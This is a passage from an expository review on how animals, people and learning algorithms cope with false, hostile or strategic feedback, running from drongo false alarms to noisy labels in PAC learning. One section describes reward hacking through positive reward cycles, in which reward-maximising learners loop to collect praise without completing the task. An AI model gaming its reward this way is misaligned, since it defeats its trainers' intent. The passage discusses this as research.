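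Flower and his colleagues played recordings to pied babblers, which drongos often target, while the birds were handling food. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after an imitation of a starling's or a babbler's alarm than after the drongo's own. In a second experiment, 22 babblers each heard sets of three alarms, 20 minutes apart. Their response weakened when all three alarms were of the same type, but not when the third was of a different type. In effect, the babblers learned to discount each type of alarm separately, so a drongo could restore their response by changing its call.

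Wild drongos appear to use this. In 151 cases where a drongo tried repeatedly to rob the same target, it changed its call 74% of the time. Drongos were more likely to change calls after a failed attempt, and those that did were more likely to succeed on the next one. The evidence for these last two results is weaker than the evidence from the playback experiments, because both are only just statistically significant (P = 0.039 and 0.045) and the drongos chose their own calls, so some other difference between the attempts might explain part of the success.

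If the effect is real, the drongo is learning too, using the babbler's reaction as feedback to choose its next false alarm. The theories of conditioning in the previous section would describe the babbler's learning well enough, with each false alarm lowering its expectation of danger when it hears that call. But they leave out that the drongo's next call depends on how far that expectation has fallen.

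The babblers could stop the thefts by ignoring drongos altogether, but they would lose useful sentries. When a drongo is present, babblers spend less time on watch and find more food. Ignoring a true alarm is also much worse than fleeing from a false one. If being caught by a hawk is a thousand times worse than losing a meal, babblers do better to flee even when only one alarm in 500 is true. Drongos can therefore keep stealing food even if few of their alarms are true. Flower and his colleagues suggest that targets able to recognise individuals could do better by judging a drongo's reputation across its different calls. Vervets carry their distrust of a caller over to a second call only when the two calls have similar meanings. The drongo researchers also note that targets might eventually get used to a drongo's whole repertoire. Selection would then favour drongos that learn more calls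 or hide who is calling.

### When it is better not to learn

The babbler learns something useful from most alarms, though an occasional mistake harms it. For some birds, the harm from one false lesson can outweigh the benefit of all the true ones. The common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs or young. The host then feeds a chick that may grow to several times the host's size. Many hosts are good at spotting cuckoo eggs, so biologists have long wondered why they fail to notice the chick.

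In 1993 Arnon Lotem offered an explanation based on how a host might learn what its young look like. Suppose a host memorises the chicks in its first nest and rejects any that look different afterwards. If a cuckoo lays in that first nest, the cuckoo chick will be the only one left to memorise, and the host will reject its own chicks in every later brood. It won't learn of its mistake, because it never keeps its own chicks long enough to see how they turn out.

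A simplified version shows how much this harms the host. A host raises three broods, each worth 1 if it is the host's own, and each has a 20% chance of containing a cuckoo. By the time the host rejects a cuckoo chick, the chick has already killed the host's young, so rejection saves only some time and food, worth 0.3 of a brood.

A host that never learns and feeds whatever is in the nest can expect 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 over three broods. A host that learns from its first brood also gets 0.8 from that one. If it has learned correctly (probability 0.8), each of the next two broods is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. If it has memorised a cuckoo, they are worth nothing. Its expected total is 0.8 + 0.8 × 2 × 0.86, or about 2.18, which is lower than the 2.4 for a host that never learns. Making cuckoos rarer doesn't reverse the result. In this version, learning does better only if rejecting a cuckoo chick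 saves more than a whole brood is worth, which is impossible.

Eggs are different because the cuckoo's egg lies beside the host's own. A host that memorises a parasitised first clutch will accept both kinds of egg, so it can be fooled again but will never throw out its own. If rejecting the cuckoo's egg in time saves 0.9 of a brood, learning to recognise eggs raises the total to about 2.69. The same host can therefore benefit from learning to recognise eggs even if learning to recognise chicks would harm it, although a cuckoo chick is easier to distinguish than a cuckoo egg. The cuckoo chick doesn't need to resemble the host's young, because it is the only chick in the nest and the host learns to accept it as its own.

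An alternative to Lotem's argument is that hosts accept cuckoo chicks because they have not yet evolved a defence. If Lotem is right, hosts should more easily learn to recognise parasites that grow up alongside the host's own chicks, as many cowbirds do. *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts of nonevicting avian brood parasites be favored?* models that case and finds that learning to recognise chicks can be worthwhile. Yet hosts of these parasites generally don't reject the chicks either, so the risk of learning the wrong chick as their own cannot be the whole explanation.

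Some hosts of the common cuckoo reject its chicks. In *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003) found that reed warblers deserted about 15% of them. They proposed that the warblers do this without having learned what a chick should look like. A cuckoo chick needs feeding for longer than a normal brood, so a parent that gives up after a fixed amount of care will abandon some cuckoos but hardly ever its own young. If that limit is innate, a cuckoo in the parent's first nest cannot change it. In Australia, some hosts of other cuckoo species also reject the chicks, and do so more readily when adult cuckoos are nearby.

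## Is praise or punishment from a teacher a reward or a message?

An animal mother who grooms her offspring for sharing food is rewarding the sharing. A human mother who says "well done" when her daughter shares a toy may be doing the same, since children enjoy praise. But she may also be telling her daughter that sharing is a good idea, which the girl can believe whether or not she enjoys the praise. Ho and colleagues argued in 2017 that people learn more from praise and punishment when they treat them as information.

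### Reward and value

The argument depends on a distinction between reward and value. Reward is a pleasant or unpleasant experience, such as eating honey. Value is a learned prediction of how much reward an action will lead to, so opening a jar has value if there is honey inside. The values of connected actions have to be consistent. If reaching into the jar is the only way to get the honey, it makes no sense to value opening the jar but not reaching in. Rewards don't have to be consistent. For example, someone who can't digest milk may enjoy ice cream and then feel sick.

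Temporal-difference learning distinguishes reward, *r*, from value, *V*. A learner can treat a teacher's praise as a reward, adding it to *r* and working out *V* from experience, or as a message, a report about *V* from someone who may already know where the action leads.

A learner who treats praise as a reward and one who treats it as a message behave differently once the praise stops. Ho and colleagues imagine a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences but no longer reads his work after he graduates. If Allen had been writing for the praise, the value of short sentences should fall, as the value of an action falls for a rat when it no longer earns pellets. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would drop from 1 to 0.11 after ten unpraised essays. If he had taken the praise as advice, he learns nothing new from the mentor's silence and has no reason to change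 his style unless he finds that it brings him no benefit. He might also have adopted his mentor's taste and come to enjoy short sentences for their own sake, which Ho and colleagues call a reward update.

Children do persist in this way. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, experimenters gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards ended, these children still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. They may have acquired the taste by eating more of the vegetable, so the study doesn't show that they had understood a message. Home studies of mothers and young children offer a better clue. Children were more likely to follow a rule in their mother's absence if she had taught it with mild and occasional feedback, which is odd if feedback works as a reward. But some children may need less correction, and Ho and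 colleagues call the evidence for their account circumstantial.

A message can also teach a learner about more than one action at a time. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny object that his mother knows is a butcher's knife. She scolds him for climbing onto the chair. If he asks himself why, he can work out that the counter and the shiny object are also off limits, without concluding anything about the refrigerator next to them.

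Such reasoning requires some understanding of what the teacher is thinking, and Ho and colleagues think this is why other animals rarely teach by reward and punishment. The evidence that they do is mostly anecdotal, such as a report of a male baboon that ate poisoned fruit and then threatened younger baboons that tried to eat it. The rarity of such teaching also limits how far Trivers's argument about parental training applies to other species, since there may be little such training to resist.

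### Praise for every step

Even an honest teacher can fail if the learner treats praise as a reward. Suppose a dog starts four steps from its house, and its owner wants it to go in. She gives praise worth 1 for each step towards the house, including the step through the door, and nothing for a step back. The session ends when the dog goes in. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

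A dog that walks straight in collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44. It can collect about 6.16 by stopping one step short of the door, then stepping back and forward again forever. At the last step before the door, going in is worth 1 and turning back is worth 4.74, so the owner would have to offer almost five times her usual praise to get the dog inside.

Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle. The owner can break it by scolding the dog for each step back. If a scolding is worth −1, the dog gains nothing by returning to the same place. In a larger garden she would have to anticipate every loop. A dog that took her praise as a message would learn that forward was the right direction at each step, and would go in. Her praise was accurate throughout, so the cycle is a simple case of reward hacking with an honest source.

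### How people teach

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used these cycles to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. In the first experiment, 39 people were asked to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. They watched the dogs make 24 single moves on a grid of nine tiles and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through doing nothing (0), to a few treats (+1).

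Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a dog could have exploited by walking in a loop. One loop, which followed the path and then cut through the garden back to the start, would have earned a dog 1.20 on average. For loops that included punishments, the researchers asked participants whether a dog would prefer the mix of scolding and praise to nothing, so the loops were not just a product of how the researchers had numbered the scale.

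Only some participants gave feedback as the researchers had expected. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Neither theory had predicted that another sixteen would reward any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

People might still remove the cycles as a dog improves. In a second set of experiments, participants trained a single dog that, unknown to them, improved on a fixed schedule. When the dog walked the loop after two days of perfect performance, it still earned 0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned an average of 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. By then, participants were giving less praise for correct steps but had not stopped. They may have been correcting the incentive, or they may have felt less need to tell the dog what it already knew.

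In the third set, three experiments with 180 participants each, the learners responded to feedback. Each participant trained one of six algorithms, presented as a dog or, in the last experiment, as a four-year-old boy. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and the other two tried to infer what the teacher wanted. Participants taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the teacher's aim learned to complete the task reliably. When the others walked back and forth collecting praise, their teachers did not give less of it. Simulated teachers that used feedback as an incentive trained all six algorithms, so the task was feasible. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to train.

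These experiments are good evidence about teachers, at least teachers of virtual pupils that never get tired or bored. They don't show that real children or dogs take feedback as a message. People do seem to expect others to take it that way. In the experiments in *Punishment*, they thought a punishment that conveyed a message but left the offender no worse off would work as well as one that left the offender worse off.

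Programmers had met the problem earlier. In 2001 Charles Isbell and colleagues reported on Cobot, a program that people trained with rewards and punishments. According to Ho and colleagues, people often stopped giving feedback once such a program had learned what they wanted, and the program then unlearned it. Programs also picked up unintended behaviour that their trainers failed to notice. One early remedy was to make programs maximize only the next reward. The dog in the example would then go in, since stepping through the door earns 1 and stepping back earns nothing, but a program trained this way cannot easily apply what it has learned to later actions. Later programs that treated feedback as comments on their behaviour were easier for people to teach.

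### Learning from chosen examples

Teachers also choose examples, and a learner can draw conclusions from the choice. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, set out how this works with two rules. A helpful teacher tends to choose examples that would make the learner believe the truth:

P(example chosen | truth) ∝ P(learner believes truth | example)

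The learner applies Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the teacher chose in this way:

P(truth | example) ∝ P(example chosen | truth) × P(truth)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each rule refers to the other, so the modellers start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would conclude, let the teacher choose with that learner in mind, and repeat until the teacher's choices and the learner's conclusions stop changing. The result can describe real teachers and learners even if they don't go through these steps.

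Suppose a newcomer wants to know how much of a riverbank has fish. There are four spots, numbered from a bridge, and the fish occupy the first one, two, three or all four. The newcomer starts out considering each possibility equally likely, and the fish are in fact in the first three. A local angler points out one spot that has fish. A helpful local would point to spot 3. A rival who wants to keep the newcomer away from the better water would point to spot 1, which also has fish. The table gives the probability that the newcomer then assigns to the correct answer, three spots.

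| How the newcomer thinks the local chose | After a tip about spot 3 | After a tip about spot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all four spots | 50% | 25% |
| At random from the spots with fish | 57% | 16% |
| To help, after one round of reasoning | 70% | 10% |
| To help, after unlimited rounds | 100% | 0% |

One tip from a helpful local is enough, because the newcomer reasons that the local would have mentioned spot 4 if it had fish. Someone who thought the local was picking at random from the spots with fish would need eleven tips, at least one of them about spot 3, to be 95% sure. But assuming the local is helpful also makes the rival's tip more misleading. A newcomer who thinks the local chose from all four spots learns nothing from hearing about spot 1 and stays at 25%, while one who fully trusts the local's intentions rules out the truth.

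People choose and interpret examples much as the model predicts. Shafto and colleagues had 18 students act as teachers in the rectangle game, marking two points inside or outside each rectangle. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles that fit this pattern. *Pedagogical learning (2017)* reports that people also choose distinctive sets of examples when they teach patterns in strings of text, and offers a proof of concept for a learning program that uses this tendency.

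In a second experiment, Shafto and colleagues tested what happens when people are wrong about how examples were chosen. They showed 84 people three lines as examples of a "widget" and asked which other lengths would count. Some sets came from a teacher and others were random, and the experimenters told people either the truth or the opposite. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, and the range was narrowest among those whose lines were actually random. Random lines tend to be close together in length, and these people apparently took that as deliberate.

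Even infants may make this mistake. If an adult repeatedly hides a toy under one container and then, in full view, hides it under another, ten-month-olds often keep searching under the first. They do this more when the adult has been making eye contact and calling them by name. One explanation is that the infants take the earlier hidings as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

### A stronger assumption

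A learner who treats praise as a reward relies on its continuing to follow the same actions. A learner who treats it as a message also relies on the teacher knowing what is good for the learner and wanting to say so. What the teacher knows can reverse the meaning of praise. Ho and colleagues describe studies in which people took praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, if they thought the teacher already knew their ability. (Similarly, the instructions that accompany a reward can change what a language model learns from it.)

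A teacher's motives matter even more, because a learner can go on believing a message after the teacher is gone. In the earlier example from Trivers's theory, sharing benefits the parent but harms the child. If the child shares only for praise, it will stop some time after the parent stops praising it. If the child believes that sharing is in its own interest, or comes to enjoy it, it may continue for years without further praise, and the persistence that helped Allen would harm the child.

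Some doubt about the source limits the damage a misleading tip can do. Suppose the newcomer at the river thinks there is a one in ten chance that the local is a rival who always points to spot 1. After a tip about spot 1, the newcomer still gives the truth a probability of 8% instead of zero. A tip about spot 3 is still completely convincing, because a rival would never give it. The newcomer would need to estimate the one in ten chance, for example by checking the local's earlier tips.

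## What do animals and people do when feedback is hostile or false?

When an opponent controls the rewards, a learner can't escape hostile feedback by ignoring it and testing things independently. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) put rats in this position. A rat started each trial at a central port, then chose the left or right port. A computer searched the rat's earlier choices and rewards for patterns and predicted which side it would pick. The rat got a reward only if the prediction was wrong.

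Every reward was real, so the feedback was never false. But it depended on the rat's own behavior, so any habit the rat formed would soon stop earning rewards. A rat that followed the law of effect, repeating whatever had just earned a reward, would be easy to predict.

### Playing against a predictor

A rat that chose at random would be safe from any such opponent. Suppose it goes left with probability *p* and the computer predicts left with probability *q*. The rat wins when the two differ, so its chance of a reward is

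*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

If *p* is 0.5, the rat's average success rate is 0.5 whatever *q* is. If *p* is 0.7, a computer that always predicts left can hold that rate to 0.3. To average more than 0.5, the rat has to work out what the computer will predict and do the opposite, which researchers call counter-prediction.

Tervo and colleagues built three competitors. Competitor 1 checked whether the rat favoured one side after a particular run of choices and rewards, and acted only if the bias was large. Competitor 2 used the same method but acted on any bias. Competitor 3 used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends into one strong prediction. The researchers also replayed the rats' choices against stronger competitors than those they had faced.

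| Rats' choices in play against | Reward they earned | Reward if replayed against competitor 2 | Reward if replayed against competitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor 1 | 41.6% | 34.4% | 30.6% |
| Competitor 2 | 43.0% | – | 35.4% |

In their first session, rats earned about as much against competitor 3 as against the other two. They must have played differently, because the choices they made against competitor 1 would have earned them only 30.6% against competitor 3. So they became harder to predict as the opponent improved.

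Some rats eventually reached 60% against competitor 1, too far above 50% to be luck, so they must have learned something about how the computer made its predictions. The rats that faced competitor 3 might have done a more elaborate version of this, or given up on prediction and chosen more or less at random.

To find out, Tervo and colleagues changed the game without signaling this to the rats. The sequence left-left-right now always earned a reward. Competitor 2 kept running in the background, and a rat also got a reward on 10% of the trials where competitor 2 failed to predict its choice. Choosing at random would earn a reward on about 16% of trials, mostly because it completes the sequence by chance on one trial in eight. Repeating left-left-right would earn a reward on 33%.

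Eight rats that had previously faced competitor 2 improved to 23.75% by the third session, about the same as rats with more than 15 sessions of practice. Sixteen rats that had faced competitor 3 reached only 14.5%, no better than random choice, even though they had examples to learn from. In the first session they happened to perform the sequence 7.3% of the time, which was not statistically different from the other group's 10.4%. They got a reward each time but still didn't perform the sequence more often.

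A rat testing a very wide range of patterns might also have missed this one. The researchers therefore simulated programs that remember the last one to six steps and learn the value of going left or right after each possible run of events. No program matched both the rats' good performance against competitor 3 and their poor performance on the hidden sequence unless the researchers cut off its feedback. The rats had therefore probably stopped using feedback, though the simulations rule out only the kinds of learner that the researchers tested.

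### What the rats' brains were doing

For more direct evidence, Tervo and colleagues used a drug to temporarily silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that earlier research had linked to an animal's internal model of its surroundings. The reward rate of rats that had mastered left-left-right fell from 25.1% to 16.7%, so they needed the region to exploit the pattern.

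Silencing the region had the opposite effect on rats playing competitor 2, raising their reward rate from 44.5% to 47.6%. Their attempts to outguess the computer had apparently made them more predictable. Against competitor 3, silencing the region made no detectable difference. The rats earned about 48% either way, just short of the 50% that coin flips would yield, as expected if they were no longer relying on an internal model.

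These rats could still learn. The locus coeruleus, a small structure in the brainstem, sends the chemical noradrenaline to the anterior cingulate cortex. When the researchers suppressed this input in five rats that had faced competitor 3, the rats learned the hidden sequence and reached 22.2% by the third session. Increasing the input in five rats that had faced competitor 2 stopped them from learning it. The groups were small, but being able to switch the behaviour in both directions strengthens the evidence. When given the drug that increased the input, rats still playing competitor 2 also earned more (48.3% instead of 41.4%).

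Tervo and colleagues think that rats first try to model the opponent and switch to near-random choice only when their models keep failing. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which an animal that has found its actions futile stops trying to change its situation. Random play was a good defence against competitor 3, but the rats kept it up for at least three sessions after the game changed, when a simple sequence would have earned them more.

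### Monkeys and mice in the same game

Researchers had already tried a similar game, matching pennies, with monkeys. Lee and Wang (2009) describe the experiment in *Mechanisms for Stochastic Decision Making in the Primate Frontal Cortex*. Three monkeys chose between two targets on a screen by looking at one, and got a reward if the computer had chosen the same target. At first the computer chose at random, so nothing the monkeys did could change their average reward. Each monkey developed a strong habit of favoring one target, and the three chose the right-hand target on 70%, 90% and 33% of trials.

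The experimenters then made the computer exploit any pattern it found in a monkey's choices. All three monkeys moved to within about one percentage point of an even split, but they still tended to repeat a choice that had won and switch after one that had lost. The computer couldn't detect this habit because it wasn't yet tracking rewards. When the experimenters added reward history to its search, the habit weakened too. The monkeys seem to have dropped each pattern only when it began to reduce their rewards.

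According to *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, each monkey played between about 28,000 and 70,000 rounds against each of the two predicting programs. Even with this much practice, the monkeys' choices didn't become fully random. Seo and Lee (2008), in *Cortical mechanisms for reinforcement learning in competitive games*, report that a simple reinforcement-learning rule accounts well for the monkeys' departures from the best strategy. Against the tougher program, rewards still changed what a monkey did next, but by much less than before.

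The toughest program these monkeys faced worked in much the same way as competitor 1, the weakest of the rats' opponents, and the rats had kept using feedback against that one. The experiments therefore don't show what the monkeys would have done against competitor 3, or that monkeys keep learning from a hostile opponent while rats give up.

Mice have since played the same program. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* (Wang, Ortega and colleagues, 2022), five mice chose by licking a left or right spout. They earned a reward on 44.0% of trials over 81 sessions, which include only those after a mouse had reached 40% three times in a row. Four other mice did an ordinary learning task, in which one spout gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 10%, and the two rates swapped without warning.

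Wang and colleagues fitted both groups' choices with a model that combined past rewards with a tendency to repeat recent choices. Past rewards had about 70% of the weight in the ordinary task and about 25% in the game. The mice in the game favoured one side for a while and then the other, changing about 35 times a session, so their choices were still not random. The computer could exploit this pattern, and the mice stayed below 50%.

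Aloor, Gauld and colleagues (2025) report in a conference abstract, *Understanding stochastic decision-making in competitive multi-agent environments*, that mice began with biased, predictable choices and became unpredictable over weeks. While the mice were choosing unpredictably, their brain activity and pupil size also reflected past rewards less.

Monkeys may sometimes outguess a computer, as the most successful rats did against competitor 1. Yale Daily News, a student newspaper, reported on a later game in which monkeys could win or lose tokens and the computer exploited their tendency to learn from rewards. Over time, the monkeys won more by countering the computer's strategy.

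### Reports from agents that lie

In the lottery experiments by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, some of the agents reporting the outcomes lied at random. In the larger experiment, 204 participants each made 360 choices between pairs of lotteries. Participants had passed a quiz on how often each agent told the truth, and before each choice a star rating showed which agent would report the outcome. Their bonus depended on the true outcomes. They chose the better lottery 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

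The table shows how far an average report moved participants towards a lottery after good news and away from it after bad news. On this scale, a shift of 0.7 roughly doubles or halves the odds of choosing the lottery again.

| Agent tells the truth | Shift towards the lottery after "reward" | Shift away after "no reward" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| 75% of the time | 0.85 | 0.14 |
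| 50% of the time | 0.61 | −0.03 |

Participants learned more from more credible agents, as they should under Bayes' rule. The reports of the agent in the bottom row carry no information, so both of its figures should be zero. Participants ignored this agent when it reported no reward, but they still learned from it when it reported a reward. Overall, they were about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after it reported a reward than after it reported none.

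An earlier experiment with 104 people found no evidence of learning from the useless agent. Its four agents were truthful on 50%, 70%, 85% and 100% of trials. Participants dealt with one pair of lotteries at a time, while those in the larger experiment tracked three. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that the extra load made useless reports harder to filter out. They had also told participants that this agent lied half the time, but not that its reports were therefore no better than chance, and some people may not have worked that out.

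Misjudging the credibility of feedback could explain much of why participants seemed to depart from Bayesian learning. For 71% of participants, a more flexible learning model did better than a Bayesian model that used the stated credibilities. When the Bayesian model could use mistaken credibilities, the flexible model did better for only 54%, which was not a significant majority.

Misjudging the agents' credibility can't explain why people gave more weight to good news, because the Bayesian models gave more weight to bad news. The gap between good and bad news in the table is about the same for all three agents, but for the two that lied, it made up nearly all of what participants learned. Some of this may be habit, since a person who repeats choices regardless of feedback looks like one who believes only good news. In simulations, habit alone produced a similar pattern, but the pattern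 varied less with credibility than it did among the participants.

This preference would hurt people dealing with someone who has something to sell. The lottery owner in the earlier example wanted people to keep playing, so a sensible player would discount his good news and believe him when he admitted a loss. Participants who treated him like the unreliable agents in this experiment would do the reverse.

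Participants also learned more from the fully honest agent than the Bayesian models predicted. Its reports had the greatest effect when they came right after a report from the useless agent about the same pair of lotteries. Honest feedback may stand out more next to lies, or people may rely on it more to make up for lies they can't ignore. Either way, they risk drawing stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. A source that tells only selected truths, like the rival who pointed to the nearest fishing spot, might therefore benefit from appearing beside obvious liars.

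Participants seem to have judged individual reports as well as agents. Suppose a participant is fairly sure that a lottery pays 75% of the time, and an agent tells the truth 75% of the time. If the agent reports a reward, the report is true with probability 0.9. If it reports no reward, the probability is only 0.5, because a true report of a loss is as likely as a false report of one after a win. Participants gave extra weight to reports that were likely to be true, more than the researchers' other models predicted. The researchers calculated these probabilities from the lotteries' real odds, which participants did not know, so the result is only a rough guide to what people were thinking. If people do judge reports this way, a mistaken first impression could persist, because they would tend to dismiss the reports that could correct it.

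### Steering people with real rewards

A source that controls rewards can mislead people without making false reports. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), the neuroscientists Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition to do this. Entrants had to arrange rewards so that people would prefer a target option to an alternative. Each participant would make 100 choices and see after each one whether it had earned one cent. Every entry had to assign 25 rewards to each option, so neither was better overall.

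An entrant could fix all the rewards in advance or let a program place them in response to the participant's choices. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules obey the rules. Someone with an accurate mathematical model of how people learn could search these for the one that steers the model most. The organisers tried this on a simulated learner that followed a standard reinforcement-learning rule. The learner chose the target 64% of the time under the best schedule they found, 55% under a schedule designed by intuition, and 53% under one designed for the wrong model.

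Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan took a related approach in 2020, but learned their model from data. They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices, trained a second program to steer the network, and then used that program to steer people.

The competition's organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They based it on the qualitative idea that people are drawn to regular patterns, rather than on a mathematical model of learning. Participants chose the target over the other option 69.8% of the time.

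The program began by rewarding only the target, in a repeating pattern. As long as the participant kept choosing the target, the gaps between rewards grew slowly, up to four trials. If the participant tried the other side, the pattern stopped, and it began again only once they had committed to the target. The program placed the other side's rewards on trials when the participant seemed sure to choose the target and so miss them. It left any remaining rewards for the last few trials.

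The target did seem more rewarding to participants. Someone who divided the rewards they received from each side by the number of times they had chosen it would usually have found a lower reward rate on the other side, because the program had placed most of that side's rewards there on trials when they chose the target. The more a participant avoided that side, the more rewards the program could hide there.

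This also makes it hard to tell why the program worked. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people value regularity in itself, and that models based only on rewards may be incomplete. But a participant who ignored patterns and chose whichever option had been rewarded more often would also have come to prefer the target. The competition shows that the design worked better than its rivals, but it doesn't separate these two explanations.

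The winning program beat the best fixed schedule by only about five percentage points, so a designer can achieve most of the effect without ever seeing a participant's choices. A fixed schedule satisfies the independence assumption in a narrow sense, because nothing a person does can change it. But the designer chose it because of how people in general are likely to respond.

Being steered was costly relative to the rewards available. Participants who faced the winning program and split their choices fairly evenly, with 40% to 60% on the target, collected 28 rewards on average. The others collected 24.6, about the same as the 25 they could have expected from tossing a coin. But the difference was worth only about three cents, so participants had little reason to look for a trick. They might have been more suspicious if much more money had been at stake.

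The effect is still much larger than that of most nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to influence it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated the average effect of nudges to be near zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But someone nudging people towards a pension scheme usually cannot control the outcomes of those people's next hundred decisions.

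### Choosing a defence

Discounting feedback works when a source lies at random and the person knows how often, but it would not have helped the rats. A rat that halved its learning rate would still have favoured the side that had been rewarded, and competitor 2 acted on even the slightest preference. Discounting would not have helped much in the choice-engineering competition either, because the rewards that participants saw were genuine. They needed to know about the rewards they had missed.

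Choosing at random would have protected both the rats and the people in the competition. In the lottery experiment, however, it would have meant ignoring the honest agent's reports, which would have reduced correct choices from 62% to 50%. Random choice also prevents a learner from using anything it might discover. On the hidden sequence, rats that chose at random were about nine percentage points behind rats that were still learning.

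Counter-prediction can help a learner exploit an opponent's strategy, but only if the learner can outguess the opponent. Trying and failing can be worse than not trying, since the rats playing competitor 2 did better with part of the brain switched off. A learner could first try to model the source and choose at random if that fails, as the rats seem to have done. But its models might also keep failing when there is no opponent, because the world is complicated. Giving up would then gain it nothing and stop it from learning more.

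A strategic source could pose a harder problem than any of these experiments did. The agents in the lottery experiments gave false reports at random, as most sources of false feedback in laboratory studies do. The computers that played against animals and steered people were programmed with an aim but used only true outcomes. A car dealer can pursue an aim with both false reports and true outcomes, by lying about the gearbox and letting the customer test-drive the car only on a flat road. The blue jay experiment described earlier came closer, because the senders could gain from false signals.

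A small change to the lottery experiment would test people in the same way. The experimenters could pay an agent whenever a participant chose the worse lottery, let it decide when to lie, and tell participants about the arrangement. Experiments with random liars can't show whether people would then become suspicious of the agent's good news or go on believing it.

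## How many false labels can supervised learning tolerate?

Theorists can calculate how much false labels will harm a program that learns from labelled examples. The harm depends partly on how many labels are false, but even more on who decides which ones. Random errors, like those of the lying agents in the lottery experiments, are fairly harmless. Far fewer errors can make it impossible to find a good rule if someone chooses where to put them.

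In supervised learning, a program receives labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and looks for a rule that will also label new examples correctly. Leslie Valiant proposed a standard definition of success in 1984. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates it with a customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During the training period, officers search every traveller and record who is a smuggler. The official then forms a rule based on features such as hairstyle and nervousness.

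The learned rule will probably be slightly wrong, and an unusual run of travellers during training could make it very wrong. Valiant's definition allows for both. Travellers arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which the learner doesn't know, and each comes with the label that the true rule gives. For any distribution and true rule, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that misclassifies less than a share *e* of new travellers from the same distribution. Computer scientists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

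The definition includes both assumptions that theorists tend to make about feedback, that it is true and that it is independent of the learner. Every label matches the true rule. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li describe as idealised the assumption that the sources of examples "always faithfully return" untainted ones. The examples also come from a fixed distribution, which doesn't respond to what the learner believes and stays the same once the learner puts its rule to use.

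Suppose the officials will accept an error rate of up to 10% (*e* = 0.1) and a 2% chance that the training fails (δ = 0.02). They have 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct. If the labels are true, the officials can discard every rule that gets even one training example wrong. A rule with a 10% error rate has a 0.9¹⁰⁹ chance, or about 1 in 97,000, of getting all 109 random travellers right. Even if all 999 other rules have that error rate, the chance that any of them survives is about 1%, which is below the 2% limit, so 109 travellers are enough.

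This method has no tolerance for false labels. If the officers overlook a single smuggler's stash, the official will discard the correct rule.

### Labels that are wrong at random

Angluin and Laird asked what happens if each label has the same probability *f* of being wrong, independently of the others. Their learner keeps the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels instead of demanding perfect agreement. A rule with a true error of *d* disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. The probability of this is

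*d*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *d*)*f* = *f* + *d*(1 − 2*f*)

As long as *f* is below one half, a rule with more true errors will have more expected disagreements. False labels make the gap between good and bad rules smaller, but they don't change the order. The learner therefore needs enough examples to see the smaller gap. With *N* candidate rules, this many will do:

*m* ≥ 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / [*e*²(1 − 2*f*)²]

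For the customs official, the formula gives these numbers:

| Labels wrong at random | Labels that the correct rule disagrees with | Labels that a rule with 10% error disagrees with | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 3,598 |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 57,565 |
| 49% | 49% | 49.2% | about 5.8 million |

Raising the share of false labels from 10% to 40% multiplies the number of examples needed by 16. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so no amount of data will help, as with the lottery agent that told the truth half the time.

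The numbers in the last column are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer. With no false labels, the formula still gives 2,303 examples, although 109 would be enough. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) mentions a later bound by Laird that grows with 1/*e* rather than 1/*e*². Even with enough data, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can still be slow. Angluin and Laird proved that this is NP-hard even for some simple kinds of rule, so no known method is fast in every case.

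The learner doesn't have to know *f* in advance. The correct rule disagrees with about a fraction *f* of the labels, so in a large sample the lowest disagreement rate of any candidate is a good estimate of *f*. But this works only if the correct rule is among the candidates. Otherwise, the learner can't tell whether the disagreement comes from false labels or from a poor set of candidate rules.

### Giving the source a choice

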